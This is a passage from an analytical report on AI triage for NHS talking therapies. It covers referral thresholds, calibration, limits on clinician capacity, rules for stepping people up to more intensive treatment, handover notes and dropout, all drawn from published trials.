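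The curve assumes that a miss does the same harm to everyone. A parent alone with a baby and a student who lives with attentive friends may be equally likely to be severe cases, but a miss could do much more harm in the parent's household. A service can draw separate curves for groups whose circumstances differ this much, or set a lower threshold for the groups that a miss would harm more.

### When clinicians can see only 2,000 people

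The calculation so far assumes that a clinician sees everyone the software refers. Suppose the service can do 2,000 assessments a month. At the strict threshold, it can assess all 1,350 people referred each month, including the 400 severe cases. At the cautious threshold, the software refers 4,275 people a month, so the queue grows by 2,275 a month. After three months the backlog is 6,825 people, which is more than three months' work, and about 760 of them are severe cases that the software correctly identified.

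If clinicians work through the list in order of arrival, each month's 2,000 assessments include about 222 severe cases at the cautious threshold, compared with 400 at the strict one. The strict threshold then does better however high R is, because more severe cases reach a clinician and clinicians see fewer people unnecessarily. At R = 99, the cautious threshold's net benefit falls from 437 to 204.

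Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, call this lower figure the realised net benefit. They show the effect with a hypothetical model for admitting patients to intensive care when only three beds are free. The bed limit cuts the model's value and changes which admission strategy is best. Allowing the hospital to convert surgical beds for very high-risk patients recovers some of the loss, but makes each false alarm more harmful. Similarly, a therapy service might use paid overtime only for people with the highest scores.

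Clinicians could instead start with the highest scores, seeing the 1,350 people above the strict threshold and then 650 of the 2,925 in the band below it. Those 650 would include at least 17 severe cases, for a total of at least 417. The other 2,275 people in the band would never be seen, because new people with higher scores arrive every month. The service would in effect have set a higher threshold without telling them. It would be better to start them on guided self-help straight away than to leave them waiting for an assessment that will not happen.

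A service shouldn't plan to fill all 2,000 places either. In the simplest queue model, with one clinician and people arriving at random, the average wait is 9 appointment lengths when the clinician is busy 90% of the time, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. Waits are much shorter when several clinicians share a list, but they also rise steeply as the last free slots fill. Leaving a tenth of the places empty on average would limit referrals here to about 1,800 a month.

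Radiology departments already use AI to move urgent scans to the front of the queue, and researchers have modelled the effect on waiting times. *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023), from the FDA, concludes that such software saves the most time in busy departments with too few staff. When nobody is waiting, changing the order makes no difference. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) counts the time saved for patients the software moves forward as a benefit and the delay to other patients as a risk.

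In a therapy service that eventually assesses everyone, severe cases that the software missed wait at the back of the queue, behind every unnecessary referral. A more cautious threshold therefore leaves fewer severe cases at the back but makes the remaining ones wait longer.

### Who gains most from a human

So far every severe case has counted the same, but some people gain far more from a therapist than others, and they may not be the people with the worst outlook.

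Two hypothetical patients want the one free place in CBT. Graham is 58, has been depressed for most of 20 years, has no job and scores 24 on the PHQ-9. His chance of remission is 15% with guided self-help and 20% with a therapist. Leila is 29, is having her second episode and scores 16. Her chance is 40% with self-help and 65% with a therapist, because she needs help with avoidance that a workbook doesn't give her. A service that ranks by severity or by poor outlook gives the place to Graham. Across 100 such pairs, that choice would produce 5 extra remissions, while giving the places to patients like Leila would produce 25.

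*The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) describes a reanalysis of a large trial of intensive blood pressure treatment. Treatment reduced cardiovascular events by 1.65 percentage points on average when people were chosen by blood pressure, the usual approach, and by 9.36 points when they were chosen because a model expected them to benefit. Both figures come from a single trial, so the gap may be smaller in new patients.

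The two approaches can also select quite different people. *Absolute risk-based versus individualized benefit approaches for determining statin eligibility* compared them for statins, which lower cholesterol, in Chinese adults. Among those aged 40 to 60, people selected only by the benefit rule had much higher cholesterol and lower blood pressure than people selected only by the risk rule. The main problem in the second group was high blood pressure, which statins do not treat.

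Psychotherapy has much less of this evidence. In a proof of concept, *A prognostic index (PI) as a moderator of outcomes*, Lorenzo-Luaces, DeRubeis and colleagues (2017) combined several patient characteristics into a single forecast and explored whether it could guide the choice between usual care, brief therapy and CBT. If people with a poor outlook turn out to gain the most from CBT, ranking people by outlook and by expected benefit would give the same order, and the dispute would be resolved. In the main trial, matched care appeared to help standard cases more than complex ones, but the trial was too small to settle the question.

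There is still a serious case for putting Graham first. Many people think a gain matters more when it goes to someone worse off, and on that view a remission for Graham is worth more than one for Leila. It would have to be worth more than five times as much to outweigh the difference in their chances. Counting only remissions also understates what a therapist might do for him. If his score fell to 17 instead of 21, he would still be ill but might be able to leave the house, and the comparison would not include that improvement.

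Ranking people by estimated benefit can also compound disadvantage, because people who are unemployed or poor often respond less well to treatment. Inoue argues that it could instead reduce inequality by identifying the people a treatment does not help, so that services can find them something better. That works only if the service has something better to offer. A low estimated benefit from twelve sessions of CBT might be a reason to offer Graham longer treatment, but not to leave him with an app.

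The disagreement matters most when the service hands out courses of therapy. A first conversation takes much less clinician time, and a clinician who has spoken to both patients will know more about what each could gain than a model can estimate from their questionnaires. At first contact, a service can reasonably use need to decide who speaks to a clinician, and leave the estimate of benefit to the discussion about treatment. *Therapists' time allocation in guided digital mental health interventions* suggests that an interview at the start and another at the end may be enough human support for many people with mild to moderate symptoms, so a service may not have to choose between a therapist and an app.

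### Which score to cut

The formula works only if p is calibrated, meaning that of every 1,000 people to whom the software gives a 3% chance of being a severe case, about 30 turn out to be one. A score can rank people correctly without being calibrated. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every prediction by ten leaves the ranking unchanged, but a patient with a 40% risk of cancer would be told it was 4% and might refuse a biopsy.

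A model can rank patients well without being well calibrated. *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* cites a comparison of two prostate cancer models in which the one that ranked patients better was somewhat miscalibrated. Those two facts weren't enough to tell which model doctors should use, whereas net benefit takes both ranking and calibration into account.

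Moving software to a new population usually breaks its calibration. Suppose the software learned from a clinic where 5% of people were severe cases, and it gives someone a 10% chance of being one. In an app where only 1% of people are severe cases, the same answers imply a chance of about 2%, provided that severe and other cases each answer the questions as they did in the clinic. That is just below a 2.6% cut-off, but the uncorrected software would still refer this person and many others like them.

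Checking calibration near a low threshold takes a lot of data. If clinicians assess 400 people whose scores are close to 2.6% and find 10 severe cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1.2% to 4.6%, which corresponds to an R between roughly 20 and 80. A new service won't know for months whether its threshold is where it intended.

A language model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for an estimate of the risk that someone needs more than self-care. Chatbots report high confidence even when they miss emergencies. Their confidence also measures how likely their advice is to be right, while the threshold applies to the risk that the person needs more care. If a model is correctly 95% sure that someone can manage with self-care, there is still a 5% chance that they can't, which may be well above the service's cut-off.

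Disagreement between models is more informative. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, tested it as a signal for human review on 300 real messages sent to a medical website about all kinds of health problems. Language models sorted each message into self-care, a routine appointment, review by a clinician within 24 to 48 hours, or emergency care. Zhou and Li then paired the models, accepted an answer when both models in a pair gave it, and sent the rest to a human. Across five pairs, the models disagreed on 32% to 43% of messages.

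| Level on which both models agreed | How often it was right |
|---|---|
| Self-care | 91% to 98% |
| Routine appointment | 54% to 63% |
| Review within 24 to 48 hours | 24% to 27% |
| Emergency care | 45% to 56% |

When models agreed on self-care, they were fairly reliable, but when they agreed on urgent review, they were wrong about three times in four. This is probably partly because every model was told to choose the more urgent level when in doubt, so two models could agree on the same overcautious answer. Some errors went the other way. Llama 3.1, the weakest of the four leading models on emergencies, put 15 of the 26 emergencies in the urgent-review group. A clinic that trusted that label would have left those people waiting for up to two days.

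The labels are not very reliable, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted them and the two researchers who revised 38% of them were not clinicians. The study paired small or cheap models, and the researchers chose messages that included more emergencies than usual. Zhou and Li do not recommend letting any of the models work alone. They suggest that services might test accepting self-care answers when the paired models agree, with regular audits, and keep a human involved in every urgent case.

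Under that policy, a human would still read 75% to 84% of the messages, because the pairs agreed on self-care for only 47 to 75 of the 300. The service with 10,000 contacts would have at least 7,500 reviews a month and capacity for 2,000. Between 2% and 9% of the agreed self-care answers were wrong. Some of those people may only have needed a routine appointment, but a service with a cut-off of 2.6% would have to find out how many.

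A service can still use disagreement, but must first turn it into a probability. Clinicians would assess a sample of people from each pattern, such as "both self-care" or "one self-care, one urgent", and count the severe cases. If 1% of people in one pattern and 6% in another are severe cases, the service can apply the formula to those rates as it would to any other score.

### Choosing R

Any threshold the software uses implies a value of R, even if nobody has thought about it. A developer who leaves the cut-off at 50% has set R at 1, and a service that uses the strict threshold when it has the capacity for the cautious one is treating R as below 38. Working out the value implied by current practice is a good start, because people often find it easier to say that a number is wrong than to produce one.

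The commissioner should make this choice and answer for it, after hearing from a panel, rather than leave it to the company that makes the software. A company that employs the clinicians saves money when R is low. One that passes people on to a public service pays nothing for unnecessary referrals but could face a lawsuit over a miss, so a high R suits it. Jamieson and colleagues recommend including clinicians, patients and family members on the panel. It also needs people who have been on the waiting list, since they bear most of the harm from an unnecessary referral and nobody else on the panel is likely to speak for them.

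There is no agreed way to elicit the threshold. The simplest is to ask about counts. Vickers and colleagues imagine a doctor who would do at most 10 biopsies to find one serious cancer, which sets the threshold at 10%. A triage panel could answer the question "How many people should we assess to find one more severe case?" An answer of 39 gives the 2.6% cut-off. It helps to convert the count to hours. At 40 minutes each, the length of the phone interview in the main trial, 39 assessments take 26 hours, more than enough time for two people to have a full course of CBT. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* suggests asking about common medical practice, which gives the panel a familiar decision to compare with.

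Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023), in *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, tried a more structured approach with groups of postgraduate students, most of them doctors. Each group listed the harms of acting unnecessarily and of failing to act when action was needed. They rated and discussed the harms, and then each person divided 100 points among them. The threshold is the share of points given to the harms of unnecessary action. For giving a patient the longer and more toxic treatment for drug-resistant tuberculosis, the groups arrived at thresholds between 50% and 53%. For switching to second-line HIV drugs, one group arrived at 24% and another at 42%.

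The participants said they would accept the results, but the method has weaknesses. When students judged individual patient descriptions instead, their thresholds were lower (24% rather than 43% for isolating a person with suspected Covid-19). A vivid story about one patient could lead people to give more points to the harm it illustrated. Some people gave a lot of weight to death even where a wrong decision would rarely cause it. A scale of 100 points may also lead groups to choose values near the middle. To reach a cut-off of 2.6%, a panel would have to give fewer than 3 points to all the harms of unnecessary referral combined, and people may be reluctant to do that after spending half the meeting on them. Panels that use both methods and get different results should discuss why before they choose a threshold.

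Before voting, the panel must agree what counts as a severe case, or it may count the same risk twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn about this when the definition of a disease already includes the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent. Suppose that one in five people with a missed severe condition comes to serious harm, and the panel thinks this harm is 200 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. If p is the chance of having the condition, R is a fifth of 200, which is 40, and the cut-off is 2.4%. If p is the chance of coming to serious harm, R is 200 and the cut-off is 0.5%. Both methods lead to the same people being referred. Combining R = 200 with the chance of having the condition would lead to far too many referrals, and combining R = 40 with the chance of harm would lead to far too few.

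The threshold will not stay right for long. Jacobs and colleagues argue that thresholds depend on local conditions and that services should re-estimate them when those conditions change. Replacing guided self-help with an AI programme would be one such change, because anyone the software wrongly keeps at the low-intensity tier would no longer have a practitioner who might notice the mistake.

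## Moving people up when they do not improve

Some people who start at the low-intensity tier will need more, however carefully a service sets its threshold at first contact. A stepping-up rule determines when the service offers them high-intensity treatment. Whoever writes the rule has to choose what to measure, how often, when to hold the first review, and which result means the treatment is not working.

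### What to measure and when to review

The PHQ-9 and GAD-7 are the obvious measures in England because services already collect both at every session. But a single score is imprecise. *Enhancing Recovery Rates* (Gyani, Shafran and colleagues, 2013) used data from the national programme's first year to calculate that a PHQ-9 score has to change by more than 5.2 points, in practice 6, before measurement error becomes an unlikely explanation. This implies that a single score is usually within about 4 points of the person's true level. Someone who scores 11 could really be at 7 or 15, so a rule that depends on one score close to 10 will make many mistakes.

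The PHQ-9 covers the past two weeks, so a score from the end of the first week of treatment partly describes the week before treatment began. Answers given on consecutive days would cover almost the same fortnight, so an AI programme need only give the questionnaires once a week. It should still respond to signs of danger in any message.

Most people also improve slowly. Stochl, Soneson and colleagues (2022), in *Determinants of patient-reported outcome trajectories and symptomatic recovery*, followed 28,810 patients at both levels of treatment in two NHS trusts. The average PHQ-9 score started at 13.5, fell by 0.9 points between the first and second sessions, and fell by 4.2 points over the first seven. In the second or third week, it is hard to tell whether someone is responding normally or not at all, but a sharp rise in the score is easier to recognise. A rule can therefore move people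 up for worsening from the start, but wait to judge lack of improvement until about the sixth week, when Hill and colleagues scheduled their review.

### A score, a change or an expected course

Ho and colleagues list the stepping-up rules in eight trials of stepped care that began with self-help. Most used a fixed score. For example, two trials moved people up if they still scored at least 15 or 16 on a depression questionnaire. Another moved them up if they had improved by less than 5 points. A trial in anxiety disorders moved up anyone who still scored above 11 or had improved by less than half. One trial used cut-offs on three questionnaires, covering depression, anxiety and daily functioning. None compared one rule with another.

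Rules like these can lead to different decisions about the same person. Suppose Nadia starts guided self-help with a PHQ-9 score of 22 and scores 16 at her sixth contact.

| Rule for moving someone up | What happens to Nadia |
|---|---|
| Still scores 10 or more | Moves up |
| Has improved by less than half | Moves up, because she has improved by 27% |
| Has improved by less than 5 points | Stays, because she has improved by 6 |
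| Is well behind the expected course | Probably stays |

In the programme's first year, people who started with severe depression scores improved by an average of 8 points by the end of treatment, so Nadia is only slightly behind. People who started with moderate scores improved by 4.5 points, so the average person in that group would fail a test requiring 5 points of improvement, even though many of them would finish below 10. A fixed cut-off therefore mostly moves up people who started with high scores, while a rule based on improvement mostly moves up people who started with lower ones.

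Nadia is still quite depressed, but she is getting better, and a few more weeks of self-help might be enough. Whether to move her up now depends partly on the queue. If a therapist is free next week, the service can reasonably wait three weeks and reassess her. If the wait is 25 weeks, as the longest was at City & Hackney, holding off for three weeks would only delay her CBT, so the service should put her on the list now, continue the self-help, and let her give up the place if she recovers.

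### Warning the therapist early

The expected-course approach compares each person with past patients who started at the same score. *Feedback-informed treatment versus usual psychological treatment for depression and anxiety* (Delgadillo, de Jong and colleagues, 2018) tested it with 77 therapists and 2,233 patients in eight NHS trusts. At each session, software compared the patient's scores with a range predicted to contain the scores of 80% of similar patients. If the depression or anxiety score was above that range, the therapist saw a red signal. Therapists in the control group saw a chart of the same scores without the range or signal.

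The feedback group also had 6.5 hours of training, which taught them to look at the chart with the patient at every session, discuss any signal, and take patients with a signal to their clinical supervisor first. They then planned how to deal with whatever was holding the patient back.

Feedback made no clear difference across all patients, but it helped those who went off track. They finished with slightly milder symptoms than off-track patients in the control group, a difference of less than 1 point on the PHQ-9 after adjustment. Of these patients, 6.5% got reliably worse, compared with 11.1% in the control group, or about one fewer for every 22 off-track patients. Dropout and the number of sessions were similar in both groups.

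Comparing subgroups that form during treatment can mislead, because the feedback might change who goes off track. That is unlikely here, since 57.7% of patients went off track in each group. The researchers did not check how often therapists took the signals to their supervisors, so the effect could be larger if therapists used the signals fully.

An alert that fires for more than half of patients is not enough by itself to decide who moves up. In the control group, where therapists saw no signal, 52% of the off-track patients still improved reliably. A service that moved everyone up at the first alert would send many people to a new therapist who would have improved without one.

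The trial did not test stepping up either, because no patient changed therapists. The benefit came from therapists changing what they did, probably with a supervisor's help. An AI programme could detect the same pattern, but it has no supervisor unless the service provides one. Its alerts should go to a practitioner who rings the person, because the trial gives no reason to expect the same benefit if the software changes its own lessons. The expected scores should also come from people who used that programme, since they may improve at a different pace from people in guided self-help.

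### An example of a stepping-up rule

The rule below is for a hypothetical service in which the low-intensity tier is a six-week AI programme and each user has a named practitioner. The response times are illustrative.

**Stepping up from the AI programme**

1. The programme collects the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 once a week. The first-contact rules about danger apply to every message.
2. *Getting worse.* If the PHQ-9 score rises by 6 points from the start, or the GAD-7 score by 4, the practitioner rings within two working days. Anyone who starts at 22 or more on the PHQ-9, or 18 or more on the GAD-7, gets a call in week two regardless, because the scales have no room to show a rise that large.
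3. *Off track.* If a score is above the expected range in week three or later, the practitioner rings within a week and agrees a change of plan. This does not automatically move the person up.
4. *Review.* The practitioner speaks to everyone in week six. If the PHQ-9 score is 13 or more, the practitioner offers high-intensity treatment. If it is 10 to 12, or the GAD-7 score is 8 or more, they decide together. Otherwise treatment ends.
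5. *Improving but still unwell.* Someone who has improved by 6 points and still scores 13 or more can join the waiting list and keep using the programme.
6. *Request.* Anyone can ask to speak to the practitioner about more intensive treatment at any time, whatever their scores.
7. *No score.* If a weekly score is missing, the practitioner contacts the person. The programme must not treat silence as improvement.
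8. The practitioner records each decision and the reason for it, including any offer the person turns down.

### How many people move up in practice

Lucock, Barkham and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Practice Research Networks (PRN)*, report a median step-up rate of 28% for the national programme's first year, with great variation between services. Thew, O’Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Blending low- and high-intensity cognitive–behavioural therapy in NHS Talking Therapies*, found that 2,934 of the 9,540 people (31%) who started one-to-one low-intensity treatment at four services in southern England went on to have at least one high-intensity session. Both rates are about three times the 9.7% in the main trial's stepped group, but the three figures do not all count the same people.

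| Source | Step-up rate | Share of whom |
|---|---|---|
| Lucock and colleagues, first year | 28% (median) | Patients in each service, with no further detail |
| Gyani and colleagues, first year | 25.7% | People who had guided self-help |
| Gyani and colleagues, first year | 54.5% | People who had self-help without guidance |
| Boyd and colleagues, fourth year of one service | About 27% | Low-intensity starters with at least two sessions |
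| Thew and colleagues, four services | 30.8% | One-to-one low-intensity starters, without PTSD, social anxiety or generalised anxiety disorder |

The group in the last row leaves out people who started with a class or an online course. It also leaves out people with generalised anxiety disorder, who needed high-intensity treatment less often, so the rate for everyone who started with low-intensity treatment may be lower. Stochl and colleagues report that 9,544 of 28,810 patients (33%) changed level, but this is not a step-up rate because it includes people who moved down as well as up.

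The gap between guided and unguided self-help matters most for an AI tier, because an unmonitored programme resembles self-help without guidance. The 54.5% is probably too high, since the analysis required at least two contacts and many people took the materials home and never came back. Guided self-help still did better when the researchers assumed that people who never returned had not improved, with 25% of people with depression recovering, compared with 9% without guidance.

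Removing the practitioner may therefore save less time than it seems. If guided self-help takes 3 hours and CBT takes 10, the rough figures used earlier, then guided self-help with a 25.7% step-up rate takes about 5.6 hours of staff time per person, including any later CBT. Unguided self-help with a 54.5% rate takes about 5.5 hours, all from the scarcer high-intensity therapists.

### What a low step-up rate can mean

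Three hypothetical services each start 1,000 people at the low-intensity tier and later move 100 of them up to high-intensity treatment, a step-up rate of 10%.

| | Service A | Service B | Service C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started at the low-intensity tier | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Still unwell at the end of it | 130 | 500 | 500 |
| Accepted an offer of high-intensity treatment | 110 | 110 | 400 |
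| Have started high-intensity treatment | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Service A made good choices about who should start at the low-intensity tier. Few of those people were still unwell at the end, and most of those moved up. Service B has a rule for moving people up, but staff seldom apply it. Service C applies its rule, but 300 people are waiting for a therapist.

The most useful second figure is the share of people still unwell after low-intensity treatment who then start high-intensity treatment. It is 77% in service A and 20% in both B and C. B and C differ in how many people have accepted an offer and are still waiting. B needs to change what its practitioners do at reviews, while C needs more therapists or fewer direct referrals to them.

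Richards and colleagues could not make this distinction in the four early services because the services could not supply outcome scores. They concluded that managers may need to plan for a step-up rate below 10%, however people are first allocated, provided there are enough high-intensity staff. The later rates of around 30% suggest this was not a fixed limit. They also warned that people could be "held" at a low-intensity step if the next one lacked staff.

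Even service A's figures need to be checked against the number of people it sent straight to a therapist. A service can keep its step-up rate low by sending almost everyone who might not improve in the low-intensity tier to a therapist at the start, including many who would have done well in that tier.

### Do services that move more people up do better?

In the programme's first year, patients were more likely to recover in services with higher step-up rates. Gyani and colleagues report an odds ratio of 2.9, which is large because it compares a service that steps up everyone with one that steps up nobody. A more realistic difference of 10 percentage points in step-up rates would correspond to recovery of about 43% instead of 40%. Only 24 services provided the data, and the analysis did not account for patients in the same service having similar results, so the estimate is less certain than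 its published confidence interval suggests.

Clark, Canvin and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency about the outcomes of mental health services (IAPT approach)*, studied the question nationally with 2015–16 figures from 209 areas. Recovery rates were lower in areas where more patients had only low-intensity treatment, and highest in areas where more patients had both low- and high-intensity treatment. The association with having both remained after the researchers accounted for waiting times, missed appointments, the number of sessions, deprivation and other factors. They recommend that services offer high-intensity treatment to people who do not recover with low-intensity treatment, instead of discharging them. Two of the researchers, David Clark and Richard Layard, helped make the original economic case for the programme.

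The recommendation is sensible, but figures for whole areas can't show what stepping up does for a patient. Take two invented areas with 100 patients each:

| | Area X | Area Y |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered after both treatments | 18 of 40 (45%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Recovered after self-help only | 33 of 60 (55%) | 35 of 80 (44%) |
| Recovered overall | 51% | 42% |

Area X steps up twice as many people as the other area and has a better recovery rate. Yet in both areas, people who had both treatments recovered less often than people who had only self-help. People move up when the first treatment has failed, so this does not show that stepping up is harmful. X's better overall rate does not show that stepping up helps, either, since X may have more experienced staff or better funding, which would improve recovery for everyone.

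For several other service features, Clark and colleagues could check whether results changed in areas where the feature changed between two years. They could not do this for stepping up, because the figures existed only for the second year. A trial that randomised services to a strictly applied stepping-up rule or to their usual practice would give a much clearer answer.

### What the handover costs

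In most English services, stepping up means a new therapist and a second wait. The new therapist has to get to know the person, assess them in more depth and plan the treatment, so the person tells much of their story again. To avoid this, Thew and colleagues tested having ten therapists trained in both low- and high-intensity work treat 43 patients, moving between the two kinds of techniques as each patient needed. Many high-intensity CBT therapists in England, probably at least half, first trained as low-intensity practitioners.

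The researchers chose patients who seemed likely to need high-intensity treatment eventually, for example because they had been ill for more than two years or had used the service before. Just over half of the sessions were still low-intensity. The researchers compared these patients with similar people from the same services who had received low-intensity treatment followed by high-intensity treatment.

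| | Blended treatment | Low-intensity, then high-intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of sessions | 11.2 | 15.5 |
| Average time from start to end | 148 days | 269 days |
| Reliable recovery | 54.1% | 44.7% |

Blended treatment took four fewer sessions and finished 121 days sooner. Four weekly sessions account for only about a month of that, so most of the rest was probably waiting and missed appointments. The difference in recovery was not statistically significant. After matching, the comparison included only 37 blended patients, and by a rough calculation the true recovery rate with blended treatment could be from 8 percentage points lower to 27 points higher. Blended patients were also more likely to get reliably worse and less likely to complete treatment, though these differences could be due to chance.

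The estimate of time saved is probably too high. Everyone in the comparison group had gone on to high-intensity treatment, usually because self-help had not been enough. Some of the blended patients might have recovered with self-help alone, and they would have needed fewer sessions anyway. Compared with everyone who had started at the low-intensity tier, including people who never stepped up, blended patients had more sessions and their treatment took about as long. Thew and colleagues expect blended treatment to cost more than ordinary stepped care because a high-intensity therapist delivers all of it.

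The therapists thought keeping the same clinician was especially valuable for older adults and neurodivergent patients, but wondered whether others might benefit from a break to practise what they had learned. An AI tier can't copy blended treatment exactly, because software can't retrain as the person's therapist. It could instead give each person a named practitioner from the first week, who would later join the first call with the new therapist. The study did not test this arrangement.

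### What an AI tier should pass on

If an AI programme had delivered self-help to the 41-year-old man from the earlier example, his new therapist could receive a note like this one.

**Handover note**

- *Reason:* PHQ-9 score of 14 at the six-week review, against 15 at the start.
- *Weekly PHQ-9 scores:* 15, 15, 13, 16, 14, 14.
- *Weekly GAD-7 scores:* 9, 9, 8, 10, 9, 8.
- *Danger:* In week four he wrote, "Some nights I'd rather not wake up." He reported no plan. A practitioner rang that day, agreed a safety plan and rang again two days later.
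- *What he tried:* He finished four of the six lessons. Planning his weekends got him swimming again. He gave up on writing down his thoughts because it "felt like homework".
- *History:* This is his third episode. An earlier self-help course did not help. He has slept badly since the spring.
- *What he wants:* Evening appointments, and help with mistakes at work.
- *Still to ask:* Alcohol. He changed the subject when the programme raised it.
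- *Checked by him:* He read this note and made one correction. He has had a warning at work but has not lost his job.

The therapist still has to assess him, but can start from what failed instead of asking him to begin again. The note leaves out an overall risk rating, for the same reason as at first contact, and quotes what he said about wanting to die. Letting him correct the note reduces the chance that the software presents his case selectively, a risk that worried the experts who advised NICE. The therapist should have access to the full conversation if the patient consents, but few therapists have time to read six weeks of messages before a first session.

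The service should count a handover as complete only when a named clinician has accepted the person and spoken to them, because the software's log may show "delivered" while the note sits in a shared inbox that nobody opens. It should record when the clinician accepts the person and when they first speak. Until they speak, the practitioner from the low-intensity tier stays responsible. If nobody has accepted the person within two working days, the system should alert the clinical lead.

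A few days after the planned call, the programme can also ask the person, "Have you spoken to your new therapist yet?" and alert the practitioner if they say no or do not reply. This catches cases in which a clinician logged an attempted call as a conversation.

The programme should also keep collecting weekly scores and watching for danger during the wait. If the man's score rises from 14 to 20 in the tenth week of the queue, the practitioner should ring him and ask the service to consider seeing him sooner. Otherwise his place in the queue depends on a score that is more than two months old.

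An app with no clinical staff cannot complete a handover of this kind. It can tell users so before they start, give them a note to take to their GP, and ask a week later whether they got an appointment. If a user did not get one, the app can help them try another route, but the developer should not count that user as escalated.

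## Dropout at the low-intensity tier

A stepping-up rule needs a recent score or a conversation, and people who have stopped treatment provide neither. Suppose 1,000 people start an AI programme, and by the sixth week 500 have recovered and 500 are still unwell. Before the review, 50 of the recovered people and 200 of the unwell ones stop logging in. The practitioners review the other 750, find 300 of them unwell and offer them all high-intensity treatment. The 200 unwell people who left get no offer, yet the review shows a 60% recovery rate and an offer for every unwell person reviewed. If 400 unwell people had left instead of 200, the recovery rate at review would have been 82%.

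A review in week six also comes late. Kampman and colleagues cite evidence that most people who drop out do so within the first five sessions. Many patients dropped out of their own Dutch trial of stepped care for panic disorder.

Some services have assumed that people who stop responding have recovered. *Service Use, Drop-Out Rate and Clinical Outcomes* (Chan and Adams, 2014) describes an NHS therapy service in Suffolk that wrote to people who missed a treatment session and asked them to get in touch. If they did not reply within two weeks, staff assumed they no longer needed the service. Someone too depressed to open the letter would leave the service in the same way as someone who had recovered.

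Chan and Adams compared the records of 50 people at each level of treatment. At the low-intensity level, nine people had dropped out and nine had declined treatment, compared with three and five at the high-intensity level. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the records of 32 of the 100 people included no reason why treatment ended. The sampling method also favoured people with many appointments, so it probably missed many people who left early.

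### A trial in which almost half the stepped-care patients left

Kampman and colleagues randomised 128 people with panic disorder at four specialist centres. Remission meant scoring below 8 on a panic scale. The 83 people in stepped care began with a CBT workbook and five half-hour meetings with a therapist, one every two weeks. After ten weeks, anyone not in remission could have 12 sessions of CBT with a different therapist. The other 45 had weekly CBT from the start, over 23 weeks.

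| | Stepped care | CBT from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Started treatment | 83 | 45 |
| Dropped out | 40 (48.2%) | 12 (26.7%) |
| Dropped out but already in remission | 5 | 3 |
| Remission among completers | 32 of 43 (74.4%) | 21 of 33 (63.6%) |
| Remission among everyone who started | 37 of 83 (44.6%) | 24 of 45 (53.3%) |

By the end of the workbook stage, 25 people had reached remission. The researchers counted 32 people (38.5%) as dropouts at that stage, including five who were already well and did not want to continue. The remaining 26 went on to CBT, where eight dropped out and only seven reached remission.

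Kampman and colleagues suspect that people who do not benefit from a CBT workbook are less likely to benefit from more CBT. Panic symptoms did fall more slowly in the second step than in the later weeks of ordinary CBT. But the second step included only people who had not recovered with the workbook, while the ordinary CBT group was not selected this way. Slower progress would be expected in these harder cases, whether or not repeating the method discouraged them.

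Dropout could also explain the small number. Twenty-seven people left the workbook stage while still unwell, more than the 26 who went on to CBT. If those 27 had also gone on and done as well, about seven more people would have reached remission, bringing the total to 44 of 83, or 53%, the same rate as with CBT from the start. This estimate is optimistic, since people who leave may respond less well than people who stay, but losses between the steps could account for the whole gap.

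Stepped care also used less therapist time, averaging 5.9 sessions per person against 9.6, partly because some people dropped out. Someone who leaves after two short meetings uses little therapist time, and a manager who looks only at hours would count that as efficiency.

### Counting completers or counting everyone

Stepped care looks better than immediate CBT among completers and worse among everyone who started. The same 128 people produce both results.

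The completer analysis is misleading because randomised groups stay comparable only if the researchers count everyone in them. Leaving out dropouts removes 35 people who were still unwell from the stepped-care group but only nine from the CBT group, which makes stepped care look better than it was. The Dutch paper reports the completer difference as significant in its discussion, but its own test gives a p-value of 0.46, so the apparent advantage could easily be chance.

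The comparison of everyone who started is fairer but also inconclusive. The gap of 8.7 percentage points was not statistically significant, and by a rough calculation, remission with stepped care could be from 27 points lower to 9 points higher than with immediate CBT. The trial also fell short of its planned 150 patients.

In this analysis, Kampman and colleagues used the last panic score of each patient who left, which assumes that nothing changed afterwards. If about eight of the 35 stepped-care patients who left while still unwell later recovered without help, and none of the nine in the CBT group did, the two groups would have done equally well. Only following up the people who left could show whether that happened, and they are the hardest to reach. Six months after treatment, the CBT group had lower panic scores, but the researchers had scores for only 32 of the 83 stepped-care patients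 and 23 of the 45 CBT patients.

A few dropouts can change a trial's conclusion. *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* describes a trial in young adults that compared AI therapy, treatment by human peer counsellors and an untreated control group. When the researchers analysed all participants, neither treatment did better than the control group. When they analysed only completers, the peer-counselled group did better than the control group (p = 0.009). The researchers attributed the difference to three dropouts. An analysis that includes only people who supplied follow-up scores is a completer analysis, even if it has another name.

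Kampman and colleagues compare the Dutch result with a similar one from a Norwegian trial by Nordgreen and colleagues (2016), which gave people with panic disorder or social anxiety disorder either stepped care or immediate face-to-face CBT. Recovery was 40% with stepped care and 43% with immediate CBT, and significantly more people dropped out of stepped care.

### Why the main English trial found no difference

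In the main English trial, dropout was 30.6% under matched care and 30.7% under stepped care. This seems to contradict the Dutch and Norwegian results, but the English trial's groups differed much less. The share of patients who went straight to high-intensity treatment differed by 28 percentage points between the two English groups, compared with 100 points in the Netherlands.

If starting with self-help raises dropout by 21.5 points, as in the Dutch trial, matched care would have reduced dropout in the English trial by about 6 points, because the effect would have applied to only 28 in every 100 patients. The English trial's margin of error was also about 6 points in either direction, and somewhat more because the researchers randomised clinicians instead of patients. It could therefore have missed an effect as large as the Dutch one, so its equal dropout figures are weak evidence that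 the low-intensity tier keeps people as well as therapy does.

The true effect may also be smaller in England. The Dutch and Norwegian trials both took place in specialist units, where patients may have expected a therapist but received a workbook. About 70% of the Dutch patients had been treated before. Kampman and colleagues report dropout of 5% to 27% from low-intensity treatment in other trials, most of them in primary care, and suggest that stepped care may suit primary care better.

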